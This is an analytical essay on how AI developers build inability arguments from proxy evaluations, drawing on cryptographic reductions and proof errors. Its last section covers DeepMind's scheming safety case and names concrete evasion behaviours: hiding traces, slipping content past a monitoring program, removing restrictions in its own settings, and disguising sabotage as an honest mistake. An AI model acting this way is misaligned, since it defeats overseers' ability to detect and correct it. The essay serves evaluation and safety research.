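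The MATCHA reduction shows why it matters how much work the person does. If a person makes the comparisons, finding one image among 1,000 takes 1,000 answers. If the images are sorted into a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture shows an animal, about 10 answers are enough. Researchers can use such reductions to compare how hard problems are without building an AI that solves them. But the resulting difficulty ranking depends on what people can do, and may not match what is hard for a language model.

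In *AI-completeness* (2007), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that the concept was worthwhile even though nobody had proved any problem AI-complete. His own candidate was deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, which no algorithm can do in every case.

In *AI-complete, AI-hard, or AI-easy*, Yampolskiy later claimed to prove that the Turing test, in which a program has to pass for a human in conversation, is AI-complete. He then classified other problems using polynomial-time reductions. The Turing test is a plausible reference problem because a judge can ask about almost any subject, so a program that always passes must be able to answer whatever an ordinary person can. But a program could pass by answering like an average person, and many threat tasks need an expert, so the test is a poor reference point for an inability argument about, say, designing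 a pathogen.

For more specific candidates, the conversion is hard to find. Some people have suggested that perfect machine translation is AI-complete, because a translator has to understand people's motives and how readers will react. The essay *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, on the site Cognitive Medium, questions this. Even a perfect translation program might help very little with robotics or machine vision, because it isn't obvious how to use what it has learned for anything else. A proof of AI-completeness would have to provide that conversion, as the MATCHA proof does for its image problem.

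### Learning reductions

John Langford, one of the designers of MATCHA, also worked on a narrower theory in which such conversions exist. A learning reduction turns a complicated prediction task into simpler ones, trains a program on those, and combines its answers. *Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks* (Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues, 2005) requires a guarantee that if the program makes few errors on the simpler tasks, the combination makes few errors on the original one, for any learning method and any distribution of examples.

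The best-known case is sorting items into k classes using only yes-or-no questions. The one-against-all method tests whether the item belongs to each class in turn, much as the MATCHA solver tests each image. The tree method splits the classes into halves, then quarters, and so on. The error-correcting code method assigns each class a string of bits, with any two strings differing in half their positions. It then trains a program to predict each bit and chooses the class whose string is closest to the predictions.

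If the program answers its yes-or-no questions wrongly at a rate ε, the combined error is at most:

| Method | Bound on the combined error | With 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One-against-all, ties broken arbitrarily | (k − 1)ε | 99.9% |
| One-against-all, improved | about kε/2 | about 50% |
| Tree | ε log₂ k | about 1% |
| Error-correcting code | 4ε | 0.4% |

The first two rows come from a later survey, *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015). One-against-all loses so much because a single wrong "yes" can spoil the answer, even though one mistake in 1,000 questions is an error rate of only 0.1%. The improved version breaks ties at random and trains the program to lean towards "yes", since missing the right class does more damage than accepting one wrong class. The code can tolerate wrong predictions for almost a quarter of the bits.

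A designer could in principle use such a code to build a CAPTCHA with a much smaller loss than MATCHA. But for each question, people would have to decide whether a distorted image came from one of about 500 originals, and few would do so.

These guarantees also give lower bounds on error, which an inability argument would use. If the code-based system misclassifies 40% of items, the program must have answered at least 10% of its yes-or-no questions wrongly. Unlike comparisons that hold only for most models, these guarantees can be chained by combining their losses, because each one covers every distribution of examples.

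The yes-or-no questions may be hard or noisy, however. Suppose an item belongs to class 1 with probability 40%, and to classes 2 and 3 with probability 30% each. The best answer to "is it in this class?" is then no for every class, so even a program that always gives the best answer provides no reason to choose class 1. Picking at random is wrong two-thirds of the time, whereas choosing class 1 is wrong 60% of the time. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2015) fix this by having the program estimate probabilities and choosing the class with the highest estimate. The same change would help the MATCHA solver if the program could report its confidence in each match.

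The conversion can also create a question whose correct answer the program cannot represent. In an example from the same survey, items in classes 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 2 and 3 on a scale, and the program can only draw a single cut-off. It can separate class 1 from class 2, or class 2 from class 3, but no single cut-off separates class 2 from the other two. One-against-all therefore performs badly, while a method that compares the classes in pairs works. A harness that breaks a proxy task into smaller questions for a model can likewise include one that is harder than the threat task.

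## Deriving a proxy task that the threat task implies

Designers of CAPTCHAs start with a problem that programs can't solve and build a test around it. Evaluators of AI models instead have to start with a threat task that they can't safely run, and look for an easier task that any model able to do the threat task could also do.

### Two grounds for trusting a proxy

Goemans and colleagues show how a developer might do this for cyberattacks. Their template begins with a risk model of an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and becomes as effective as an apprentice in cybersecurity. The proxies are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. In these puzzles, the solver has to get past a system's defences to find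 a hidden string. The evaluators set a pass mark for each set by measuring what people at different skill levels score without the AI model.

Goemans and colleagues consider the proxies adequate if a model's failure to reach the pass mark implies that the risk model is "of no concern". They say this implication might hold either because the challenges are similar to steps the attack requires or because performance on them strongly predicts success at tasks essential to the attack.

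Only the first ground has the form of a reduction. If a challenge is a necessary step of the attack, then a model that completes the attack also solves the challenge. An evaluator could cut that step out of the record of a successful attack and submit it as an answer to the proxy. If the challenge is only a strong predictor, the record need not contain an answer to it, and a dangerous model can be an exception to the correlation, as with the quiz on chess openings.

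The proxy task has to be a necessary step of the attack or something easier, because a puzzle that only resembles the step may need a trick that the real attack doesn't. Every route to the attack must also need that step. If the attacker needs the model both to find a weakness and to exploit it, failure on either the finding challenges or the exploiting challenges rules out the attack. But a non-expert could look up a published weakness and use the model only to exploit it. A model that can't find weaknesses may then still be dangerous, so the evaluators need it to fail both sets. The template's phrase "in either task suite" could mean that failing one suite is enough or that the model must fail both.

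Balesni and colleagues recommend drawing such relations as a graph of capabilities, then either testing every capability in the graph or being confident that failure on the tested ones predicts failure on the rest. The second option again relies on prediction.

The pass mark needs an argument of the same kind. Suppose apprentices score 60% on a broad set of challenges. A model that is excellent at exploiting flaws in web software and poor at everything else might score 20%, yet could still help a non-expert attack websites as well as an apprentice would. To derive the pass mark, evaluators have to estimate the lowest score a dangerous model could get, which may be well below the typical apprentice's score.

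Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, consider a model that manipulates its developer's staff. They distinguish direct inability arguments, in which the model fails at a realistic imitation of the whole attack, from indirect ones, in which it lacks an ability that the attack requires, such as planning or understanding what other people believe and want. They consider indirect arguments weaker because the list of required abilities has to cover every way the attack could work. They say a model that understands people well but plans poorly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. That attack doesn't require planning, so failing a planning test doesn't show that the model can't carry it out.

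Direct arguments require a lot of testing, however. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example threshold, 99% confidence that the model succeeds at each task less than 0.1% of the time. Meeting that threshold takes about 4,600 consecutive failures per task, and a realistic attempt at manipulation needs a human target. Evaluators will often have to use a proxy task that is easier than the threat task.

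### Five stages of a research project

There are four common ways to make a threat task easier, and a harmless example can illustrate all of them. Suppose that the threat task is a machine-learning research project whose aim is a method that beats a published result. It has five stages:

1. Design the method and the experiments.
2. Collect and clean the data.
3. Write the training code.
4. Run the experiments.
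5. Analyse the results and write them up.

Suppose also that a model has a 50% chance of completing each stage once it has completed the ones before. It then completes the whole project about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The evaluators don't have the resources to run many complete projects, so they look for a task that takes fewer resources to run and that any model able to complete the project could also do.

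### Testing some of the projects

The simplest way to save effort is to test fewer projects. Each project in the test is also an instance of the threat task, so it needs no conversion. A model that can complete every project can complete the ten in the sample.

But an inability argument also has to rule out models that can complete only some projects. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of them and always fails the rest. It has a 35% chance of failing all ten projects in a random sample, and the evaluators would need 29 different projects to bring this below 5%. If they pick the projects by hand, they may include none that the model can complete. A user can choose projects the model can complete, as criminals can choose easy targets.

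The hidden premise is therefore that the sample includes projects as easy for the model as any that a user would attempt. Evaluators could try to meet it by testing the easiest projects first, but they would need to know which projects are easy for the model. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on this. It tested eight models on 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions and recorded the fastest human team's time on each, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without guidance, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The models solved 73% of the remaining challenges at least once.

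Human solving times therefore predicted the models' limit well, but not perfectly. An evaluator who tested a single easy challenge might have picked one of the 27% that no model solved, and concluded that the models couldn't solve any.

### Supplying the results of earlier stages

Evaluators can also do the early stages themselves. They give the model a finished design and clean data, and ask only for the training code. Let s₁ to s₅ be the model's chances of completing each stage after it has completed the earlier ones. Then

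P(whole project) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅ ≤ s₃,

because none of the other factors exceeds 1. So if the model almost never gets the training code to work after a good start, it almost never completes the project. In the example the bound is loose, since s₃ is 50% and the true figure is 3%, but it errs on the safe side.

Supplying earlier results usually makes the later stages easier. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) tested AI systems on a complete research workflow and, for three harnesses, also on each stage separately, so that mistakes from earlier stages didn't carry over. It reports that the three harnesses' scores for carrying out experiments were 19.5, 31.4 and 18.9 points higher when the stages were tested separately.

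The bound relies on two premises. The first is that the supplied work suits the model at least as well as its own would. Suppose the model, working alone, designs a small network that it understands and then gets the code to work half the time. The evaluators supply an expert's design that requires an unfamiliar software library, and the model succeeds 2% of the time. They conclude that it completes at most 2% of projects, when it actually completes 3%. To guard against this, they can also start the model from its own designs and data, on projects where it produced them, and use the higher of the two success rates.

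The second premise is that every successful project goes through stage three. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested a similar premise for the milestone method, which Mary Phuong and others had proposed earlier that year. The method multiplies together the measured success rates of all the stages. They applied it to ten tasks that involved running code and solving logic and mathematics questions, and ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times from each milestone. They started the later milestones from the model's own earlier successes, so the inputs suited the model.

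Højmark and colleagues found that milestone-based estimates of a model's success rate were accurate when a complete run counted as a success only if the model gave every intermediate answer in the right order. The true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for one task in ten. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside for seven in ten, and the method consistently underestimated what the model could do, because models reached the answer by routes that skipped or reordered the milestones. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favoured the method, and they expect the bias to be larger in complex real tasks.

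### What multiplying the stages adds

Multiplying the stages' success rates gives a much smaller upper bound than using a single stage's rate, which makes the method attractive for an inability argument. But it needs a further premise, such as that success at each stage is independent of success at the others. Suppose a model can do all five stages on one project in ten and none on the others. Evaluators who supply the earlier results for randomly chosen projects will measure a 10% success rate at every stage. The product of the five rates is 0.001%, but the model completes 10% of projects. The bound from stage three alone would have been 10%, which is correct.

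*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) states the premise exactly. Whatever the model has done before, its chance of passing a milestone must be no higher than the chance measured from the evaluators' prepared starting point. The paper calls this the transport assumption and points out that milestone tests don't check it. The assumption fails in the example because a model that has completed stage one by itself must be working on one of its good projects, and will certainly complete stage two.

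They reanalysed a result from Phuong's 2024 tests, in which two early Gemini models tried to implement a research paper in four milestones. Each model failed all ten runs at every milestone. The bound depends heavily on whether one accepts the transport assumption. Forty failures at one milestone would show, with 97.5% confidence, that the model completes the task at most 8.8% of the time. If the same forty failures are spread over four milestones and the success rates are multiplied, the bound is about 0.006%. The assumption accounts for the whole difference, a factor of nearly 1,500.

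Even with the assumption, the guarantee depends on how much progress the model loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts a user could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt. The answer is between 169 and 185, depending on the method of proof, if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but 10 if the model keeps the milestones it has passed.

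Research projects are closer to the second case, because working code doesn't disappear when an experiment fails. The 3% in the example assumes that the first failure ends the project. If the model can retry a failed stage without losing progress, and has ten attempts in total, it finishes all five stages 62% of the time.

### Choosing the stage

Any necessary stage of the threat task gives a valid implication, but it supports an inability argument only if the model fails it. The hardest stages differ between models. *ARE-bench* (2026) tested seven recent models on seven stages of AI research. On average they passed the coding stage on 71% of tasks and the design stage on 59%. GPT-6.1-Sol was best at five stages, Claude Opus 5.5 at design, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at preparing data and the computing environment. The best and worst models were 36 percentage points apart on design. A developer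 who used one model's failure at design to argue that it couldn't do the threat task can't assume that the next model will fail at design too.

### Accepting a weaker result

A third way to make the proxy easier is to lower its success criterion. The evaluators could count stage three as passed if the training code runs to the end, even if the resulting method performs poorly. A project can't beat a published result unless its code runs, so success at the project implies success at the proxy. This construction depends least on how a particular model works, because the implication follows from what the two criteria mean.

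The implication fails if the proxy task's pass criterion only looks weaker than the threat task's. Suppose the threat task requires beating a published result, and evaluators of the proxy task use a checklist that covers the statistical tests, a study of which components matter, and the format of the report, passing any project that completes half of it. A model could beat the published result and still fail the proxy task by skipping most of the list. The checklists in *ARE-bench* are stricter still, since a task passes a stage only if every applicable item in that stage passes. That is reasonable for judging the quality of research, but for an inability argument, evaluators should pass a stage whenever its output is good enough for the next stage to work.

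Automatic scoring can add unintended requirements. In coding benchmarks, a program often has to use particular function names so that the tests can find the functions, and a model that writes correct code under other names fails. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) compared ways of giving models these names, and found that the choice affects both how many tasks they solve and how much of the reference solution the hints give away. An evaluator who wants to rule out a danger should disclose the names, because withholding them makes the proxy harder than the threat.

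A weaker criterion also stops ruling models out sooner. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) cites results on a set of complete research tasks, in which agents finished up to about 70% of the required steps on average but every step on at most 3% of tasks. If the proxy were to finish half the steps, the best of these agents would often pass it. Similarly, an agent in *ResearchGym* (2026) completed 26.5% of sub-tasks on average but improved on the supplied baseline in only 1 of 15 complete runs. Even that single success would disprove a claim that the agent cannot improve on the baseline, leaving only a claim about how rarely it does.

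### Granting time, tools and hints

The last construction gives the model more help than a user would have. A model that can complete the project in ten hours without hints should also complete it in twenty hours with them. This holds if the model can ignore help it doesn't need, but the evidence shows that models don't always do so.

Zhang and colleagues gave each model the Cybench challenges with and without guidance. The guidance was a series of questions leading up to the final one, such as which file contains the account credentials. It raised the scores of four models, lowered those of three and left one unchanged. Llama 3.1 405B went from 7.5% to 15%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without guidance, fell from 17.5% to 15%. With 40 challenges, each of the three falls is a single challenge and may be due to chance. The step limits also differed. A model had 15 steps without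 guidance but only five per question with it, so guided models were at a disadvantage if they needed more than five steps on the final question.

Extra tools also helped some models and hindered others. With an interactive terminal and the best of three attempts counted, GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%, a loss of three challenges, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% to 20%, a gain of one. Zhang and colleagues suggest the tools let a model do more but also make its work more complicated.

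Newer evaluations have also found that the effect of hints depends on the model. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) told models what kind of data each tool would return. This raised one model's success rate from 66% to 89%, but another's only from 97.5% to 99.2%, which could be chance. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) asked models to reproduce known improvements to the training of a small language model, which resembles stage three of the example. When the hint was pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), adding a written description made o3-mini substantially worse and R1 better. Averaged over all the models, the fullest hints still gave the best results.

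Instructions on how to work can also make a model fail tasks it would otherwise solve. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 attempted 80 tasks with and without instructions to research, plan, write and then check its work. At medium reasoning effort, it solved eight tasks only with the instructions and four only without them. Some of the four losses may be chance, but an evaluator who ran only the instructed version would have recorded failures on four tasks the model had solved without the instructions.

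Evaluators can avoid this problem by running the proxy both with and without help and counting success in either condition as a pass. The implication then holds again, because a model that needs no help can pass without it.

Hints also help evaluators tell shallow failures from deep ones. METR (2024), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, advises evaluators to make a basic effort at elicitation and then sort the remaining failures by whether more effort would easily fix them. If the model writes good training code but looks for the data in the wrong folder, the evaluator should correct the mistake and let the run continue, because a user would soon do the same.

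Phuong and others proposed a way to estimate how often a model would succeed alone from how much expert help it needed. At each step the model suggests several actions, ranked by how likely it is to take them, and a human expert picks the first useful one. Picking the first suggestion multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/2, and picking the second multiplies it by 1/6. Højmark and colleagues found that this underestimates the true rate on every task they tried. The formula lowers the estimate at every step, even when the model needs no help. Suppose a task has ten steps and any of the model's suggestions would work at each one. The model would succeed every time without the expert, but the formula gives a success rate of at most 1/1,024. The formula in effect assumes a loss factor without justifying it, and the error makes models look safer than they are.

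### Writing the claim down

A cryptographer's theorem specifies the conversion, the loss and the attacker. A developer who relies on a proxy could write the same things down, and add the premises that nobody has proved. For the research project, suppose that the evaluators combine all four constructions and that the model fails every test. The claim might read like this:

| Part of the claim | What the designer would write |
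|---|---|
| Transformation | Evaluators draw 60 different projects at random from a published list. They supply an expert's design and clean data, and ask for the training code. The model passes if the code runs to the end, with or without hints, in twice the normal time. |
| Who performs it | Evaluators prepare the inputs beforehand. A script starts each run and checks the code. The model does nothing except write and test the code. |
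| Loss | On easier projects, the model passed half as often with the expert's inputs as with its own, so the loss factor is 2. It passed none of the 60 projects. With 95% confidence, it would pass at most 5% of such projects, and complete at most 10% of them from start to finish. |
| Attacker covered | A user who cannot write code, has this version of the model without further training, and makes one attempt at a project from the list. |
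| Premises left to judgement | Every such project needs new training code. The loss is no larger on hard projects than on easy ones. The list contains projects as easy as any that a user would choose. A user could not give better hints than the evaluators did. |

The 10% comes from the inequality p ≤ L(u + e) with the imitation error e set to zero, which is optimistic. The claim also doesn't cover users who retry or have a friend who can write code. A developer who wants to cover such users has to run a different test.

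Critics can now dispute specific lines of the claim. They can test the first premise by looking for a project that a model could complete by adapting existing code, or test the loss factor by repeating the comparison of inputs on harder projects.

Uncertainty about the premises also limits how much the test can show. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and use these to calculate how confident to be in the conclusion. If the evaluators were 90% sure of each of the four premises, and the premises were independent, they could be only about 66% sure that all four hold. Running the test on 600 projects instead of 60, again without a pass, would lower the bound from 10% to about 1%, but would not make any premise more likely to be true.

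The UK AI Security Institute adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's results approach the pass mark. In the example, a model that passed none of the 60 projects but wrote code that nearly ran on 20 of them would give the same bound as a model that never came close. Slightly better hints or slightly more suitable inputs might have turned many of those near misses into passes, so the evaluators should trust the second and fourth premises much less for that model.

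## Finding errors in security proofs and in inability arguments

Writing out a claim line by line, as in the research project example, lets critics dispute it but does not make it true. Cryptographers have published security proofs for decades, and other cryptographers have found serious errors in many of them, sometimes after people had used the schemes for years. Outsiders have only begun to examine inability arguments this closely.

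### Accepted proofs that were wrong

Koblitz and Menezes describe a small case that we can check by hand. A recipient of many RSA signatures can save time by checking them together. She multiplies the signatures, raises the product to the public exponent, and compares the result with the product of the message hashes. Suppose the modulus is 77, the exponent is 7, and the owner has signed a message with hash 41, for which the signature is 6. An attacker wants to slip in a message with hash 5 that the owner never signed:

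1. He multiplies the genuine signature by 5, which gives 30.
2. He adds seven copies of the new message to the batch, each with the signature 1.
3. The signatures now multiply to 30, and 30⁷ leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 77. The hashes multiply to 41 × 5⁷, which also leaves 2, so the batch passes.

The designers had published a proof that this was impossible. The proof holds only if all the messages in a batch are different, and their definition of security didn't include that condition.

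The gap in Bellare and Rogaway's 1994 proof for OAEP was harder to see. They reasoned that nobody can make a valid ciphertext without asking the random oracles for certain hash values. The reduction has access to these hash requests, so it can work out the message and answer the attacker's decryption requests without the secret key. In 2001 Victor Shoup pointed out that the attacker also has the ciphertext he is trying to read. He may be able to alter it into another valid one without making all the hash requests that the reduction needs.

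Shoup demonstrated this with a specially designed one-way function in place of RSA. OAEP turns a message into two scrambled parts, s and t. Shoup's function leaves s readable and hides t, but lets anyone flip chosen bits of the hidden t. Flipping a bit of s flips the same bit of the message if the attacker adjusts t to match, and he can compute that adjustment from hash values he requests. The decryption service then returns the altered message, and he flips the bits back to recover the original.

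RSA doesn't have this weakness, so later proofs could establish the security of OAEP with RSA, but their reduction is looser. It roughly squares the success probability, so an attacker who succeeds once in a thousand attempts gives a solver that succeeds about once in a million. The gap in the original proof had gone unnoticed for seven years.

OCB2, a method for encrypting and authenticating a message together, had no such escape. Phillip Rogaway published it with a proof in 2004, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2009, and cryptographers found practical attacks on it in 2018. The method derives a series of secret masks for each message. For every block except the last, the sender combines the text with a mask, encrypts it, and applies the mask again. For the last block, the sender encrypts the block's length combined with a mask and uses the result as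 a pad to hide the text.

To forge a message, an attacker asks for the encryption of two blocks, the first of which is the number 128, the length of a block in bits. The sender's calculation for this block is almost the same as the one for the pad of a one-block message, so the attacker can construct a one-block ciphertext for which most of the masks cancel when the recipient checks it. The authentication tag that the recipient expects is then the pad from the original second block, which the attacker knows because he has both the text and the ciphertext of that block. The proof relied on a theorem about masked encryption that holds only if nobody uses the same mask in both ways. The genuine message and the forgery together break this rule, although no single message does.

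Hugo Krawczyk's HMQV, a method for agreeing on a secret key, failed much sooner. He designed it in 2005 as a faster version of an earlier protocol, MQV, and gave a proof of its security. In MQV, each device checks that the public key it receives is a valid member of the group. This check seemed unnecessary for Krawczyk's proof, so he dropped it. Within the year, Alfred Menezes circulated a paper showing that the proof was flawed and that some versions were open to the attack the check had prevented.

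A small example shows why the check matters. Suppose a device raises any number it receives to a secret power, 5, and returns the remainder after division by 7. An attacker sends 6, whose powers leave remainders that alternate between 6 and 1. The device returns 6, so the secret is odd. The attacker then sends 2, whose powers leave remainders that repeat as 2, 4, 1. The device returns 4, so the secret leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3. The only number below 6 that fits both results is 5. In a real protocol the attacker doesn't see these results directly and has to work harder.

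### Why errors last, and what they mean

Koblitz and Menezes list ten important proofs with errors. Judging by the papers' dates, six of the errors took at least seven years to find, and one took eleven. The list includes Coron's argument that full-domain-hash signatures can't have a tight proof, which Kakvi and Kiltz corrected after ten years.

Seven of the ten proofs appeared at the two leading cryptography conferences. Koblitz and Menezes blame the field's publishing practices. Authors write to conference deadlines and put proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read, and researchers build careers by publishing new papers rather than by checking old ones. Cryptographers posted fewer than four papers a week to their main preprint archive in 2002, and about 24 a week in 2018.

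An error in a proof may be harmless or may hide a real attack, and the same is true of a large loss factor. Koblitz and Menezes think that cryptographers should assume an attack exists until they have ruled it out. The errors that Mridul Nandi and his co-authors have found in about a dozen proofs support this caution. Researchers repaired several of the proofs, sometimes with a weaker guarantee, but two of the schemes were completely insecure.

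### "Proof" or "argument"

In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2004) opened a long dispute by claiming that the theorem-proof style of mathematics was "of limited relevance" to the security of real systems and often led to confusing papers. They object to the word "proof" because it suggests complete certainty and a technical text that only specialists can question. They prefer "argument" because people expect to be able to follow an argument and disagree with it.

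Menezes (2012), in *Another Look at Provable Security*, quotes a referee who said that responses to these papers ranged "from visceral hatred to adulation". Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, accused the two critics of "post-modern cryptography", implying that they denied scientific progress, a charge they reject. Goldreich, Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell hold that rigorous proofs have been turning cryptography from an art into a science. Katz also called it snobbery to reject such proofs because they fall short of the standards of pure mathematics.

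Koblitz and Menezes agree with Katz on that point, and they concede much of the case for proofs. Writing a proof forces the author to be precise. The proof rules out some types of attack, so testers can concentrate on others and on the assumptions. A step that is hard to prove may also reveal a weakness, as Regev's condition on the size of random errors did. But they warn, as they did about avoiding random oracles, that changing a scheme to make a proof possible can weaken it.

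Mihir Bellare's dispute with Koblitz and Menezes was about what a correct theorem means. In 2006 Bellare published a proof for NMAC, a close relative of HMAC. He estimated from it that, for messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks, NMAC would be safe for about 2⁴⁴ requests with the hash function MD5 and 2⁶⁰ with SHA-1. But his reduction uses a pair of messages that must exist and that nobody knows how to find. In 2012 they pointed out that anyone who allows a solver such information must also allow it in attacks on the reference problem. Those attacks do much better than guessing keys, which lowers the guarantees to at most 2²² requests with MD5 and 2³⁰ with SHA-1.

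Bellare replied that the use of such information was inherent in his framework, and that he had expected readers to know this. Other theorists defend the practice because a proof that covers attackers with unfindable information seems stronger. Koblitz and Menezes answer that such a proof also needs a stronger assumption, which nobody knows how to test. Theirs is the better argument, because Bellare had compared his theorem with the wrong attacks, and someone choosing a hash function would have relied on his numbers.

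"Argument" is a safer word than "proof" for outsiders, who can't be expected to know the conditions. But the demand for proofs also helped critics. Shoup could find the gap in the OAEP proof because Bellare and Rogaway had committed themselves to definite steps instead of merely giving their opinion that the scheme was secure.

### The five stages

Koblitz and Menezes divide provable security into four components, and add the interpretation of the theorem as an ideal fifth stage. Things can go wrong at each of them:

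| Stage | What the cryptographer has to do | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Description | State every step of the protocol, including checks | HMQV omitted the check on public keys |
| Definitions | Say what the attacker can do and what counts as a win | The usual definition for message authentication codes ignores how long a device takes to check a tag |
| Assumptions | Name the problems that must be hard | In 2021 researchers found a fast solution to a problem that Schnorr's blind signatures need to be hard |
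| Proof | Show that a successful attacker would refute an assumption | The OCB2 proof applied a theorem whose condition didn't hold |
| Interpretation | Tell users exactly what the theorem guarantees | Bellare's estimates for NMAC |

The definition failure in the table can be serious. Some software compares a tag with the correct one byte by byte and stops at the first difference. An attacker who measures the delay can find a 16-byte tag one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

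### What machine-checked proofs remove and what they leave

Computers are best at catching errors made at the proof stage. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, describes how cryptographers write the security game and the attacker as programs that use random choices, then split the proof into small steps. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, verifies each step. Barthe and others built a library for this, CertiCrypt, and then a separate tool, EasyCrypt. Researchers have used EasyCrypt on encryption schemes, voting protocols and part of Amazon's key management service. In another project, researchers carried a security proof for RSA-OAEP down to machine-level code. They also checked that translating the program hadn't introduced secret-dependent branches, which can leak information through timing.

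Dziembowski, Fabiański and colleagues (2026) present Hopscotch, a framework for such proofs in the proof assistant Lean. Their introductory example concerns an attacker who repeatedly submits two messages of equal length. He receives an encryption either always of the first or always of the second, and has to tell which. The assumption is that nobody can distinguish an encryption from a random string. The proof changes the game a little at a time, which cryptographers call game hopping:

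1. Start with the game in which the attacker receives encryptions of the first message.
2. Replace each encryption with a random string. An attacker who noticed the change could distinguish encryptions from random strings, which contradicts the assumption.
3. Pretend that the random string came from the second message instead. Nothing changes, because its length is all that it has in common with either message.
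4. Replace the random string with an encryption of the second message. This relies on the assumption again.

The proof uses the assumption twice, so if no attacker can distinguish encryptions from random strings with an advantage of more than one in a million, no attacker can win the game with an advantage of more than two in a million. Hopscotch builds the solvers and derives the bound from the chain of hops, and Lean checks both. Hopscotch can also handle chains whose length depends on how many requests the attacker makes.

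A checker of this kind would have rejected the proof for batches of RSA signatures until someone added the condition that the messages differ. It would also have required a proof that OCB2 meets the condition of the theorem about masks. But Dziembowski and colleagues leave the running time of the reductions for readers to check, because Lean has no convenient way to reason about it, so a reduction that solved the reference problem by trying every possibility would pass the check even though it proved nothing useful. Readers also have to judge the assumptions and whether the game resembles real use.

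Users of EasyCrypt also have to trust that its rules of reasoning are sound. According to Barthe, the tool has no formal account of what its programs mean, so users can't prove the rules sound inside it.

TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, shows how much the choice of model matters. Researchers had analysed it by hand, with automated tools and with a partly automated machine-checked proof. In 2019 Drucker and Gueron nevertheless found an attack on the option in which two machines share a key in advance. If each machine can act as both client and server, an attacker can send one machine's messages back to it, and it will accept them as coming from the other. Earlier analyses hadn't modelled a machine that plays both roles with the same key.

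AI tools can now do some of the formal work. Dziembowski and colleagues used several of them to write Lean code. One, Aristotle, received only the statement of a result and produced a proof, including its own intermediate definitions and lemmas. Since Lean checks the steps regardless of who wrote them, readers can concentrate on whether the final statement expresses the intended claim.

### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

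Most inability arguments aren't formal enough for a proof checker, so people have to look for the errors. In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. It concerns the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company and runs roughly as follows:

1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it understands its own circumstances and can use that knowledge.
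2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. It therefore can't cause severe harm in this way.

For stealth, DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, it cited expert consensus.

The second premise rests on proxy tests, five of which measured stealth and eleven situational awareness. The stealth tests included covering up traces, phrasing forbidden content so that a monitoring program missed it, and steering a person towards a bad decision. In most of the awareness tests, the model could finish its task only if it noticed a restriction in its own settings and removed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tests and failed enough of the awareness tests that DeepMind concluded it lacked these abilities.

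*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind and set out to show that the model wasn't safe to use, to counter the developer's bias towards its own argument. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly, listing some of the argument's weaknesses and releasing the tests, but they found faults at all five of Koblitz and Menezes's stages.

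### The review, stage by stage

In its description of the system, DeepMind does not specify whether "the model" includes the software that runs it, its memory and its tools. It also does not specify whether "internal deployment" means deployment within Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Android and Chrome. The reviewers drew up their own model of the system, with eleven components, including the human reviewers, access controls and logs. In their view, DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model itself.

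This omission matters because the other components can supply abilities the model lacks. A model that can't work out where it is running may find out from its instructions or from notes kept between sessions. A model with little skill at concealment may still do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless.

The argument also doesn't define "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" or "basic" situational awareness. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers couldn't test the claim without a threshold for severe harm, so they set one at roughly a billion dollars of losses, a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

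The reviewers looked for counterexamples to the main assumption, that severe harm requires both abilities. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither incident involved stealth. But the Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold, and both incidents are only indirectly relevant because they were accidents, while DeepMind's argument is about scheming. If ordinary oversight can miss an honest mistake this costly, a scheming model might only need to make its sabotage look like an honest mistake.

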